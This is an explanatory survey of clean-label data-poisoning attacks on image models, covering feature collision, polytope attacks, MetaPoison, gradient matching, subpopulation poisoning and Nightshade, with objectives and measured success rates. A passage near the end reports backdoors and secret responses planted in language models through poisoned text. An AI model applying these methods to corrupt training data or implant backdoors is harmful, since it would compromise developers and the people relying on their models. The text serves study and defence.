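The convex polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues extends this idea to many dimensions. A convex polytope is the shape formed by a set of points and everything between them, such as a triangle with its interior. The attacker crafts several images whose features surround the target's, instead of one image whose features match the target's.

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let the crafted images $x_1, \dots, x_k$ all carry the label $y$, and suppose that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

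$$h(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, h(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

For any other class $i$, let $D_i(z) = (w_y - w_i)\cdot z + (b_y - b_i)$ be the amount by which the score of $y$ exceeds the score of $i$ at a point $z$ in feature space. Because the weights $c_j$ add up to 1, the constant term passes through the average unchanged, and

$$D_i(h(x_t)) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, D_i(h(x_j))$$

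If the output layer puts every crafted image in class $y$, each $D_i(h(x_j))$ is positive. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so $y$ also scores higher than $i$ at the target. This holds for every other class $i$, so the output layer must put the target in $y$.

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier puts all the crafted images in $y$ and the target in another class. The guarantee therefore holds only if the polytope contains the target.

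To find such images, the attacker minimises the gap between the target and the nearest weighted average, summed over $m$ substitute networks:

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\,\{c^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|h^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_j c^{(i)}_j h^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|h^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

Each pixel in a crafted image must stay within a fixed amount of its value in the base image. Dividing each network's term by the size of the target's features keeps any one network from dominating the sum. The weights on the crafted images can differ between networks, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each. This constrains the search much less than a collision does, and the crafted images showed almost no trace of the target.

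In practice, the guarantee rarely applies exactly. Five points span at most four dimensions, while a feature space has hundreds or thousands, so in a network the attacker has never seen, the target will almost certainly lie slightly off the polytope. For this case, Zhu and colleagues argue only that the target is more likely to be close enough to a polytope than to a single point. If the attack can tolerate some fixed error, the region within that distance of the polytope is larger.

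Zhu and colleagues compared feature collision with the convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on 48,000 images, froze them, and fitted new output layers to 500 other images, 50 from each class. Five of the 500, or 1%, were images of ships crafted to get a particular frog classified as a ship. The attacker had 18 substitute networks of six designs, trained on the same 48,000 images. The experiment covered 50 frogs and eight target networks. Six of the targets shared a design with the substitutes but had different weights, and two had designs the attacker had never used. With the same substitutes and the same number of crafted images, feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each network, while the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them.

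### Moving the target to the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that once the target is just inside the polytope, the error in that objective is zero and nothing pushes the target further in. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside.

Aghakhani and colleagues gave every crafted image the same weight, $1/k$, instead of searching for weights. The attacker now minimises the distance between the target's features and the plain average of the crafted images' features, which puts the target at the centre. To check that the improvement came from centring, they compared equal weights with nine other fixed sets. The more even sets generally did better, especially against network designs the attacker had not used. The original attack had found fairly uneven weights, roughly as if only three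 of the five images contributed.

They repeated the frog-to-ship experiment with the search limited to 800 rounds. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model classified the frog as a ship, averaged over the eight networks.

| Crafted images among 500 | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| 10 (2%) | 51.25% | 57.75% |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds only modestly more often than the convex polytope attack, but it is much faster. It took seven minutes to craft ten images, while the convex polytope attack took 603 minutes because it spends most of its time looking for weights. The faster method lets an attacker craft more images, and using more images raised the success rate more than changing the method did. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 28% of the time with three images and 75% with 25.

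Larger pixel changes helped much less. Success rose from 4.5% when each pixel could change by 1% of its range to 40% at 5%, and then stayed roughly level. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred instead because real frogs in the training data were close to the target. These frogs kept the boundary in place and sometimes caused the retrained models to classify the crafted ships as frogs. With five crafted images, the models classified only 84% of them as ships, so the proof's assumption that the model classifies all of them correctly often failed.

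Frogs and ships were a slightly easier pair than average. A somewhat stronger version of Bullseye Polytope succeeded 47% of the time on them, compared with an average of 41% over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Overlap in training data made a larger difference. When the attacker's substitute networks had no training images in common with the network under attack, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

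Centring also makes it easier to attack an object rather than a single photograph. An attacker who wants a particular car misclassified cannot know what angle it will be photographed from. Aghakhani and colleagues took five photographs from around the car and centred the crafted images on the average of the photographs' features. With five crafted images, the attack succeeded on about 50% of photographs from new angles, over 16 percentage points more than when they used only one photograph.

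### When the attacker has one network to practise on

Eighteen substitutes trained on the right data are a lot to give an attacker. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues gives the attacker just one network. Its CIFAR-10 test uses 25 crafted images among 2,500, and its test on TinyImageNet, a collection of somewhat larger photographs, uses 250 crafted images. Aghakhani and colleagues report results on both tests and add some of their own on CIFAR-10, including one on a network with the same design as the attacker's but different weights. All the networks had frozen features.

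| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker's own network | CIFAR-10, same design, other weights | CIFAR-10, other designs | TinyImageNet, attacker's own network | TinyImageNet, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 4–7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 4–8% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 6–9% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds far more often than the other two attacks when the attacker has the exact network. When the weights differ, even if the architecture is the same, its success rate on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10%. The gap between it and the other two attacks is then too small to support much of a conclusion, given 100 trials per setting.

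The benchmark's stricter pixel limit probably explains little of this fall. In the earlier experiment with 18 substitutes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 33% of the time at a limit of 3% of the pixel range, which is almost the same as the benchmark's 8 levels out of 255. The number of substitutes seems to matter more. Crafted images that surround the target in 18 feature spaces are more likely to surround it in another than images that surround it in only one. When the attacker had the exact network, the convex polytope did worse than a plain collision on TinyImageNet, so its advantage seems to come mainly from combining several substitutes.

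### Newer tests and newer encoders

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of feature collision, succeeds more often than the original. In October 2026, *SAGE* reran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 crafted images, again giving the attacker the pretrained ResNet-18 that the developer would use. Feature collision succeeded in 15% of 20 trials when pixels could change by up to 8 levels, and in 35% when they could change by up to 22. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% at every limit tested.

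These averages hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 100 clean output layers on a frozen ResNet-18. They ranked test images by how confidently the models gave the right answer throughout training, and kept only those that all 100 models classified correctly at the end. They then attacked the highest- and lowest-ranked of these images, with crafted images making up 1% of the training data.

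| Attack | Hardest targets | Easiest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

An attacker who can pick any target would succeed much more often than average, but one who needs a particular face or file misclassified may be stuck with a hard target. The original collision almost never works on this network when the clean model learns the target early and confidently, even though the attacker knows every weight.

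A ResNet-18 is much smaller than the encoders that many developers now build on. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to match photographs with their captions, and DINOv2, from Meta, learned from photographs without any labels. Anyone can download standard versions of both, so when a developer trains an output layer on a public encoder, the attacker can use the exact same feature extractor, which makes the attack easiest. Shafahi and colleagues gave the same reason in 2018 for assuming that their attacker knew the network.

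First, a collision requires that small pixel changes can move an image's features a long way in such an encoder. CLIP meets this condition. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) changed AI-generated images by less than 5% of the pixel range, so they looked almost the same, but their features moved far along the main directions of CLIP's feature space. The test covered only a small set of images because the search takes a lot of computation, and it moved the features along general directions instead of towards a chosen target.

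Other attacks have aimed for the features of a chosen image. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) attacked the largest DINOv2 model with small pixel changes meant to give one image nearly the same features as a visually different one. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) alters an image so that its features approach those of a "threat image" picked by the attacker, who doesn't know what task the developer will use the encoder for. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) fools AI-generated image detectors built on frozen encoders, and its attacker knows nothing about the detector's final layers.

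All four studies alter the image being classified rather than poisoning training data, so they provide evidence only about the first step of a feature collision, crafting the image. The second step depends on how far one mislocated example moves a newly trained boundary, which test-time attacks don't measure. The ResNet-18 success rates don't establish the effect on CLIP or DINOv2 either, because it also depends on the number of features, the amount of training data and the distance between classes.

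The choice of encoder may also give developers some protection. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) searched for images whose features matched those of a given photograph. The search produced images that people could not interpret when it used ordinary CLIP, but recognisable copies of the photograph, including small details such as text, when it used versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes. If matching a target's features requires looking like the target, a crafted frog image would have to look like an airplane, and a person would no longer label it a frog.

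## What changes when the whole network is retrained?

End-to-end training changes $h$ itself, so two images that had nearly the same features before may end up with very different ones. The developer can either fine-tune all of a trained network or train one from scratch, starting from random weights. When the developer trains from scratch, the attacker has no existing features to match.

### How retraining undoes a collision

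Shafahi and colleagues crafted a frog image that overlapped with a particular airplane image in the original network's feature space. They added the frog to the CIFAR-10 training data and fine-tuned the network, a scaled-down version of the older image network AlexNet, for ten epochs. After retraining, the frog was back among the other frogs in feature space, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary in the output layer had not moved.

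The early layers had reacted strongly to pixel changes that people barely notice, and training on the crafted image with the label "frog" corrected this. This resembles adversarial training, a defence in which developers train on subtly altered images with their correct labels. Because training can correct the crafted image's features, it doesn't have to move the boundary, and the target stays where it was.

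To make the two images harder to separate, Shafahi and colleagues put a faint copy of the target into the crafted image. Before running the collision search, they replaced the base image with a blend:

$$x_b \leftarrow \gamma\, x_t + (1-\gamma)\, x_b, \qquad \gamma = 0.3$$

They also crafted about 50 images from different base images instead of one. A network can learn to ignore one odd pattern of pixels, but it is less able to find features that separate the target from 50 varied images that all contain a trace of it. Retraining then pulled the target's features into the wrong class along with those of the crafted images, while the boundary again moved by only a fraction of a degree.

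With 50 crafted dog images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the retrained network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. A fainter overlay, at 20% opacity, worked less often. A similar attack that used frogs succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack failed if the collision search, the overlay or the variety of base images was missing.

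### Simulating the next two training steps

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, stopped aiming at features and aimed at the result of training instead. Their method uses two loss functions, which measure how far a model's answers are from given labels. The training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ covers the whole training set with its correct labels. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ covers only the target, with the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for crafted images $X_p$ that make the adversarial loss low after the developer has minimised the training loss:

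$$\min_{X_p}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta; X_p)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. Solving this exactly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through an entire training run. MetaPoison traces it through only two steps:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0; X_p), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1; X_p)$$

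$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The attacker simulates two ordinary training steps of size $\alpha$, checks how strongly the resulting network predicts the wrong label, and adjusts the pixels to strengthen that prediction.

Images crafted on one network at one point in its training did not work on newly initialised networks, so Huang and colleagues averaged the adversarial loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. After each adjustment of the pixels, every network trained for one more epoch, and any network that finished training started again from new random weights. Crafting 500 images took about six hours on a GPU.

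Huang and colleagues first tested the method in fine-tuning, under conditions close to those of Shafahi and colleagues, with an attacker who knew the starting weights. The success rate reached 100% at about 25 crafted images among 50,000 (0.05%), without the overlay that the older attack needs. In their plot of the features from one successful attack, the crafted images were not close to the target or even among its class. The target still crossed the boundary after fine-tuning, so something other than a collision moved it.

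MetaPoison also worked on networks trained from scratch. With a budget of 500 crafted images, or 1% of the data, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision failed at every budget. Each rate comes from ten targets and six networks per target. MetaPoison's success rate fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, although a single altered dog image occasionally worked on one of the networks. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training settings. At a budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of attempts over 20 trained models.

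Because the attacker optimises the result directly, the crafted images need not belong to the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. Someone could prevent a system from recognising them later by submitting altered photographs of their own face. In one test, altered images of birds caused all 20 networks to misclassify a target bird, but this required altering 10% of the training data, which in CIFAR-10 is every image of a bird.

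### Imitating a mislabelled image

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target to the training data with the wrong label. Training would then push the weights towards that label at every epoch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, crafted correctly labelled images that produce a similar push. Let

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

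The first gradient, $g_t$, is what the mislabelled target would contribute to training. The second, $g_p$, is what the $P$ crafted images contribute, where $\Delta_i$ is the small change to image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is its correct label. The attacker takes a trained clean network, holds its weights fixed, and chooses the changes that minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

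The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of the gradients varies too much over a training run. This method is called gradient matching.

A first-order approximation shows why this should work. If the developer takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along the training gradient $g$, the adversarial loss changes as follows:

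$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_t \cdot g$$

When the angle between $g_t$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees, a step that improves the model on its correctly labelled training data also moves it towards mislabelling the target. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the gradient of the adversarial loss is zero.

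The attacker aligns the gradients for one set of weights, but the developer's network passes through many others, and this is the weak point of the argument. To check it, Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment throughout training. On clean data the alignment was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker, but on poisoned data it stayed positive to the end.

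Gradient matching needs one trained network, whereas MetaPoison used 24, and it processes only the images the attacker will alter. It also succeeded more often when Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered by up to 16 levels per pixel. Gradient matching worked in 90% of 80 attempts, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 1.25% for feature collision. The two collision methods did much better on a shallow six-layer network with changes of up to 32 levels, where feature collision reached 52.5%, Bullseye Polytope 79% and gradient matching 86%.

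Developers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, a practice called data augmentation. Augmentation cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not allowed for it. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the images, the rate rose to 91%.

The largest test used ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When 0.05% of the photographs had their pixel values changed by at most 8 levels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Crafting the images took less than four GPU hours, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days. They also tried one target on Google Cloud AutoML, with much larger pixel changes. The attacker's label was among the service's five most likely answers in all five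 runs, and first in one.

### Which settings mattered

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues first appeared in June 2020, between the MetaPoison and Witches' Brew papers. It tested whether earlier attacks had succeeded only because of convenient settings. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced each attack roughly as published, then changed one part of the setup at a time. The table gives the results for two attacks. In the original conditions, the feature collision test used 50 images with overlays and fine-tuned every layer, while the convex polytope test retrained only the output layer.

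| Change to the original conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Standardised pixel values and data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the developer's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Network first trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
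| Developer's network differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Feature collision lost most of its success under nearly every change. A 30% overlay can change a pixel by as much as 76 levels, so the 8-level limit probably explains much of the fall to 7%. The convex polytope attack held up well under the same limit and even improved when the network had first been trained on different data, but it was weak against an unfamiliar network and data augmentation.

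Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained with SGD, the usual choice for image networks, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their numbers support this for the convex polytope attack, although their main text gives the attack's success rate under SGD as 19% instead of 12%. But with augmentation, feature collision did slightly better under SGD than under Adam, contrary to their conclusion.

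They also questioned how many images an attacker could realistically place. When they searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole. This limit matters for the ImageNet result because gradient matching alters images from the class the attacker wants the target to join. If the classes are about equal in size, 0.05% of the dataset is half of that class. The benchmark's own TinyImageNet test also alters half a class, 250 of 500 images.

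### The reply from gradient matching

The benchmark also includes a test in which the developer trains from scratch with augmentation, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, the attacker uses a ResNet-18 to craft 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the developer trains one of three network designs. Geiping and colleagues submitted their attack, and Schwarzschild and colleagues included it in the final version of the benchmark. The last row of the table comes from Geiping and colleagues, who crafted the images on six networks, two of each design.

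| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | TinyImageNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% | 32% |
| Gradient matching, six networks | 49% | 38% | 35% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, gradient matching was the only attack that clearly worked on networks trained from scratch. When the attacker used six networks to craft the images, the same images succeeded against all three designs at least a third of the time. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know which design the developer will use, but does have to include it among the six networks. The success rates were well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had reported with larger pixel changes.

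Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet is surprisingly high for an attack built on frozen features. The 25 trials are too few to rank the attack above gradient matching, but the rate is far higher than Bullseye Polytope's rates on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that VGG16 classifies only about 59% of TinyImageNet's test images correctly, which suggests that many targets may already be near a decision boundary.

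### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments confirm that gradient matching works when the network is trained from scratch, and they found a higher success rate on ResNet-18 than the benchmark did. *SAGE* placed 500 crafted images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. At a limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, compared with 45% in the benchmark. It succeeded in 95% at 16 levels and 100% at 22. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but a much larger experiment by Xu and colleagues found a similar rate. They tried to move each of 100 airplanes into all nine other classes, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. At a budget of 1%, the average success rate was 79%.

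That average combines very easy cases with hard ones. In 59% of the combinations, the attack succeeded on all eight networks, but in 17% it succeeded on fewer than 40% of them. As with frozen features, Xu and colleagues could partly predict which cases would be easy from clean training runs, this time by counting how often each test image was labeled correctly. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the images with the highest counts and 94% of the time on those with the lowest. Some of the success on the second group probably wasn't caused by the poison, since across all ten classes a clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations.

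The finished model's confidence was a poor guide to which inputs were vulnerable. In one comparison, the average confidence at the end of training was above 99.8% for both of two groups of airplanes. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group that clean networks had classified correctly almost throughout training, and 90% of the time on the group they had classified a little less consistently. A developer who looks only at the final model could mistake a vulnerable input for a safe one.

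The difference between targets grows when the attacker has fewer crafted images. For dogs, a budget of 1% gave success rates of 96% on the most consistently classified images and 99% on the least consistent. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the rates were 26% and 66%. Success also depends on the network design. On VGG-13, attacks with a 1% budget moved the most consistently classified images into the attacker's class only 9% or 22% of the time, depending on the class.

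On TinyImageNet, which has twice as many images as CIFAR-10 and 20 times as many classes, both leading attacks still work when the network is trained from scratch. With a budget of 0.05%, Xu and colleagues measured average success rates of 25% to 94% for gradient matching and 34% to 75% for Bullseye Polytope across several groups of targets. *SAGE* reports 30% for Bullseye Polytope with 250 crafted images. Consistency during training did not predict which TinyImageNet images were vulnerable, perhaps because the networks had only 500 training images per class. These retests all use ResNet-18 or VGG networks, so they provide little evidence about the much larger image models now in use.

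*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) extends MetaPoison's two-step look-ahead by computing gradients through an entire training run. With ordinary training settings, these gradients changed too erratically to be of much use. Making the network wider, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its outputs helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. A poisoning attacker usually can't choose those settings for the developer. The paper's own poisoning experiment aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than change its answer for one target.

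Gradient matching also works on text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues used it to teach language models secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data. The models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch with less than 0.005% of the text poisoned. Larger models don't necessarily require more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

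## Can a whole class or concept be relabelled?

Almost every attack described so far changes the model's answer for one photograph that the attacker already has. The main exception was the Bullseye Polytope test on new views of a car. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024), Chen, Dutta and colleagues ran broader tests of whether correctly labelled poisons work on pictures the attacker has never seen.

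### From one photograph to a car or a species

They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker alter 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16 levels per pixel. One test targeted a particular car, photographed from many angles. Another targeted a species of bird, using photographs of different individuals. The attacker had some of the photographs, and the attack success rate is the share of the others that the poisoned network put in the attacker's chosen class.

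The attack builds on gradient matching, in which correctly labelled images push the network's weights in the direction that a mislabelled target would. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the attacker's photographs with the wrong label, averaged over all of them, and $g_p$ the average gradient for the crafted images. The original method compares only the directions of the two. Chen and colleagues multiplied that comparison by the squared distance between them, so that their lengths have to match as well:

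$$D = \|g_p - g_t\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_t}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_t\|}\right)$$

They also retrained the attacker's own network four times while crafting the images, so that the gradients reflected the poison's effect so far. The table compares the two versions.

| Network | Car, direction only | Car, direction and distance | Species, direction only | Species, direction and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
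| Small convolutional network | 30% | 76% | 14% | 51% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 84% | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 90% | 60% | 71% |
| MobileNetV2 | 67% | 82% | 37% | 65% |

Clean networks gave the attacker's answer at most about 1% of the time, so the poison caused nearly all of this effect. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, but the new version did better in every column and on every network. Images crafted on a VGG11 also moved the car 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 61% of the time on LeViT-384, which has a very different design.

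Bird species were harder than cars, presumably because two birds differ more than two views of one car. The test used the 20 species that CIFAR-10 networks already classified most accurately, so it doesn't cover birds that the networks often misclassify.

The developer could weaken the poisons by compressing the training images or reducing their colour depth, but a slight blur made no difference. Heavy JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate on the car from 90% to 0.07%, but also lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 84%. Reducing each colour value to two bits cut the success rate to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

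An attack on many images at once works better when the images are alike. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, used ordinary gradient matching to attack 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, again with 500 crafted images. When they picked the 30 at random from one class, the attack changed the model's label for 7% of them on average. When they picked 30 that lay close together in feature space, the average was 13%, and the best of 24 attempts reached 95%. These percentages cover only images that the attacker had used for crafting.

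### Subgroups, whole classes and wrong labels

In that paper's main attack, the attacker picks a subgroup, takes examples of it from a separate dataset, and adds them to the training data, all with the same wrong label. This raises the model's error rate on unseen members of the subgroup, and Jagielski and colleagues call the increase the target damage.

Clusters in a network's feature space were usually easier to attack than subgroups defined by attributes, such as age and race in a set of face photographs. A group is easier to relabel as a whole when the network already represents its members similarly. The choice of layer also mattered. On a small CIFAR-10 network, attacks on the five most vulnerable subgroups caused an average target damage of 33 percentage points when the clusters were built from the last layer, compared with 19 when they were built from raw pixels.

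Just 126 mislabelled images in a training set of 25,000 (0.5%) raised the error rate on one CIFAR-10 subgroup by 74 percentage points. In a network that classified faces by gender, 29 mislabelled faces among 7,000 raised the error rate on one subgroup by 50 points. On both tasks, accuracy outside the five worst-hit subgroups fell by about 1 to 3 points.

Those results, however, are for the worst-hit of about 100 clusters. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found that subgroups of a census dataset differed widely in vulnerability even under the strongest known attacks. An attacker who needs a particular subgroup may therefore do less well than one who can choose any. The damage also depends on how well the attacker knows the developer's network. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find the clusters,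 target damage on the most vulnerable subgroups dropped to about 16 points.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't avoid this kind of attack. Suppose the $n$ training examples come from $k$ separate subgroups, and the learner chooses each subgroup's label using only that subgroup's examples. At least one subgroup has no more than $n/k$ examples. An attacker can match these one for one with mislabelled examples, and the learner then can't distinguish the correct half from the mislabelled half. So at most $n/k$ mislabelled examples are enough to make the learner return its original answer less than half the time. With 100 subgroups, this is 1% of the data. The proof assumes that no person checks the labels.

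The same reasoning explains why the attack needs wrong labels. Adding ordinary, correctly labelled members of the subgroup would only reinforce the correct label. An attacker who wants to keep the labels correct has to alter the images so that their features no longer match what they show, as Chen and colleagues did.

Class-oriented poisoning targets an entire class, which takes many more poisoned images if the number needed grows with the size of the group. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so one mislabelled image for each would mean 5,000 poisons. This figure is an extrapolation from the subgroup results, and fewer images might have the same effect if they were carefully crafted. The attack would also be hard to hide, because a network that got one of ten equally sized classes entirely wrong would lose about ten percentage points of overall accuracy.

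A model with thousands of concepts is a different matter, because each concept accounts for only a tiny share of the data.

### How Nightshade changes what a word means

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures to produce new ones from a written prompt. They have concepts rather than a list of classes. The word "dog" in a prompt leads to pictures in one region of feature space, and "cat" leads to pictures in another. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs.

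They began with a dirty-label version that paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Around 1,000 such pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, even against large public models. But software that checks whether captions match pictures caught 89% of the pairs. Nightshade keeps the captions honest and needs far fewer images. To attack "dog", the attacker does the following:

1. Collect real photographs of dogs with their captions, and keep captions whose meaning is closest to the word "dog".
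2. Ask a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. These typical cats are called anchor images.
3. Alter each dog photograph slightly, until its features resemble those of an anchor image.

The third step is essentially the search used in a feature collision. With $F$ for the generator's image encoder, $x_t$ for the dog photograph and $x^a$ for the anchor, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that minimises

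$$\|F(x_t + \delta) - F(x^a)\|^2 + \alpha \max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\big)$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look to people, and the second term penalises any change above the limit $p$. One image takes about a minute and a half on a GPU.

The resulting picture looks like a dog to people and has a caption about a dog, but its features are close to those of a cat. Training on it links the word "dog" to cat features. A classifier with the same link would call some cats dogs, because it goes from features to words. A generator goes from words to features, so it draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

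Nightshade needs fewer images than the mislabelled version because its images all change the model's weights in a similar direction. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, and their captions mention other things, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out. Nightshade's anchor images are all typical cats, and its captions all focus on dogs. Shan and colleagues also tried adapting Glaze, their earlier tool for disguising an artist's style, but it needed about 800 images to succeed, roughly as many as the mislabelled version.

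### How many images each model needed

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) across four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three were public models, two versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd, which they updated with 100,000 new images.

With 50 poisoned images, the attack success rate was already 70% to 80%. The table gives the rates for 200 images, first when the attacker crafted them with the same model and then with the worst of the other three models.

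| Model attacked | Training | Crafted with the same model | Crafted with the least suitable other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | From scratch, 1 million images | 96% | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Update, 100,000 images | 87% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Update, 100,000 images | 91% | 72% |
| DeepFloyd | Update, 100,000 images | 90% | 79% |

The attack therefore carries over to unfamiliar models much better than the collisions on CIFAR-10 did, but the definition of success is looser. Shan and colleagues counted an image as a success if a CLIP classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one in the prompt. If the prompt asked for a dog, a dog too distorted to recognise would count, as would a cat. Their published examples do show the attacker's chosen concept once the attacker uses more than 100 images, but the success rates measure how often the model fails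 to draw what the prompt asked for. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time.

The damage also began before it appeared in the success rate. Some pictures that the classifier still accepted as correct showed dogs with six legs, and people judged only 40% of the accepted pictures usable after 25 poisoned images and 20% after 50.

### Why rare concepts move more easily

A hundred poisoned images may be enough to poison a concept in a training set of hundreds of millions, because they compete mainly with the far smaller number of clean images of the same concept and its close relatives. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, and "dog" appears in about 0.1%.

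When Shan and colleagues added clean images related to the target concept to the training data of the model they trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the number of related clean images. In a separate test of the version with mislabelled images, rarer objects were easier to corrupt. The number of images of related concepts, such as puppies and wolves for "dog", predicted success better than the frequency of the word alone.

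If that ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "alien", whose related images make up 0.012% of the set, would take about 1,400 images, while "portrait", at 3.28%, would take nearly 400,000. Nobody has tested the ratio at that scale.

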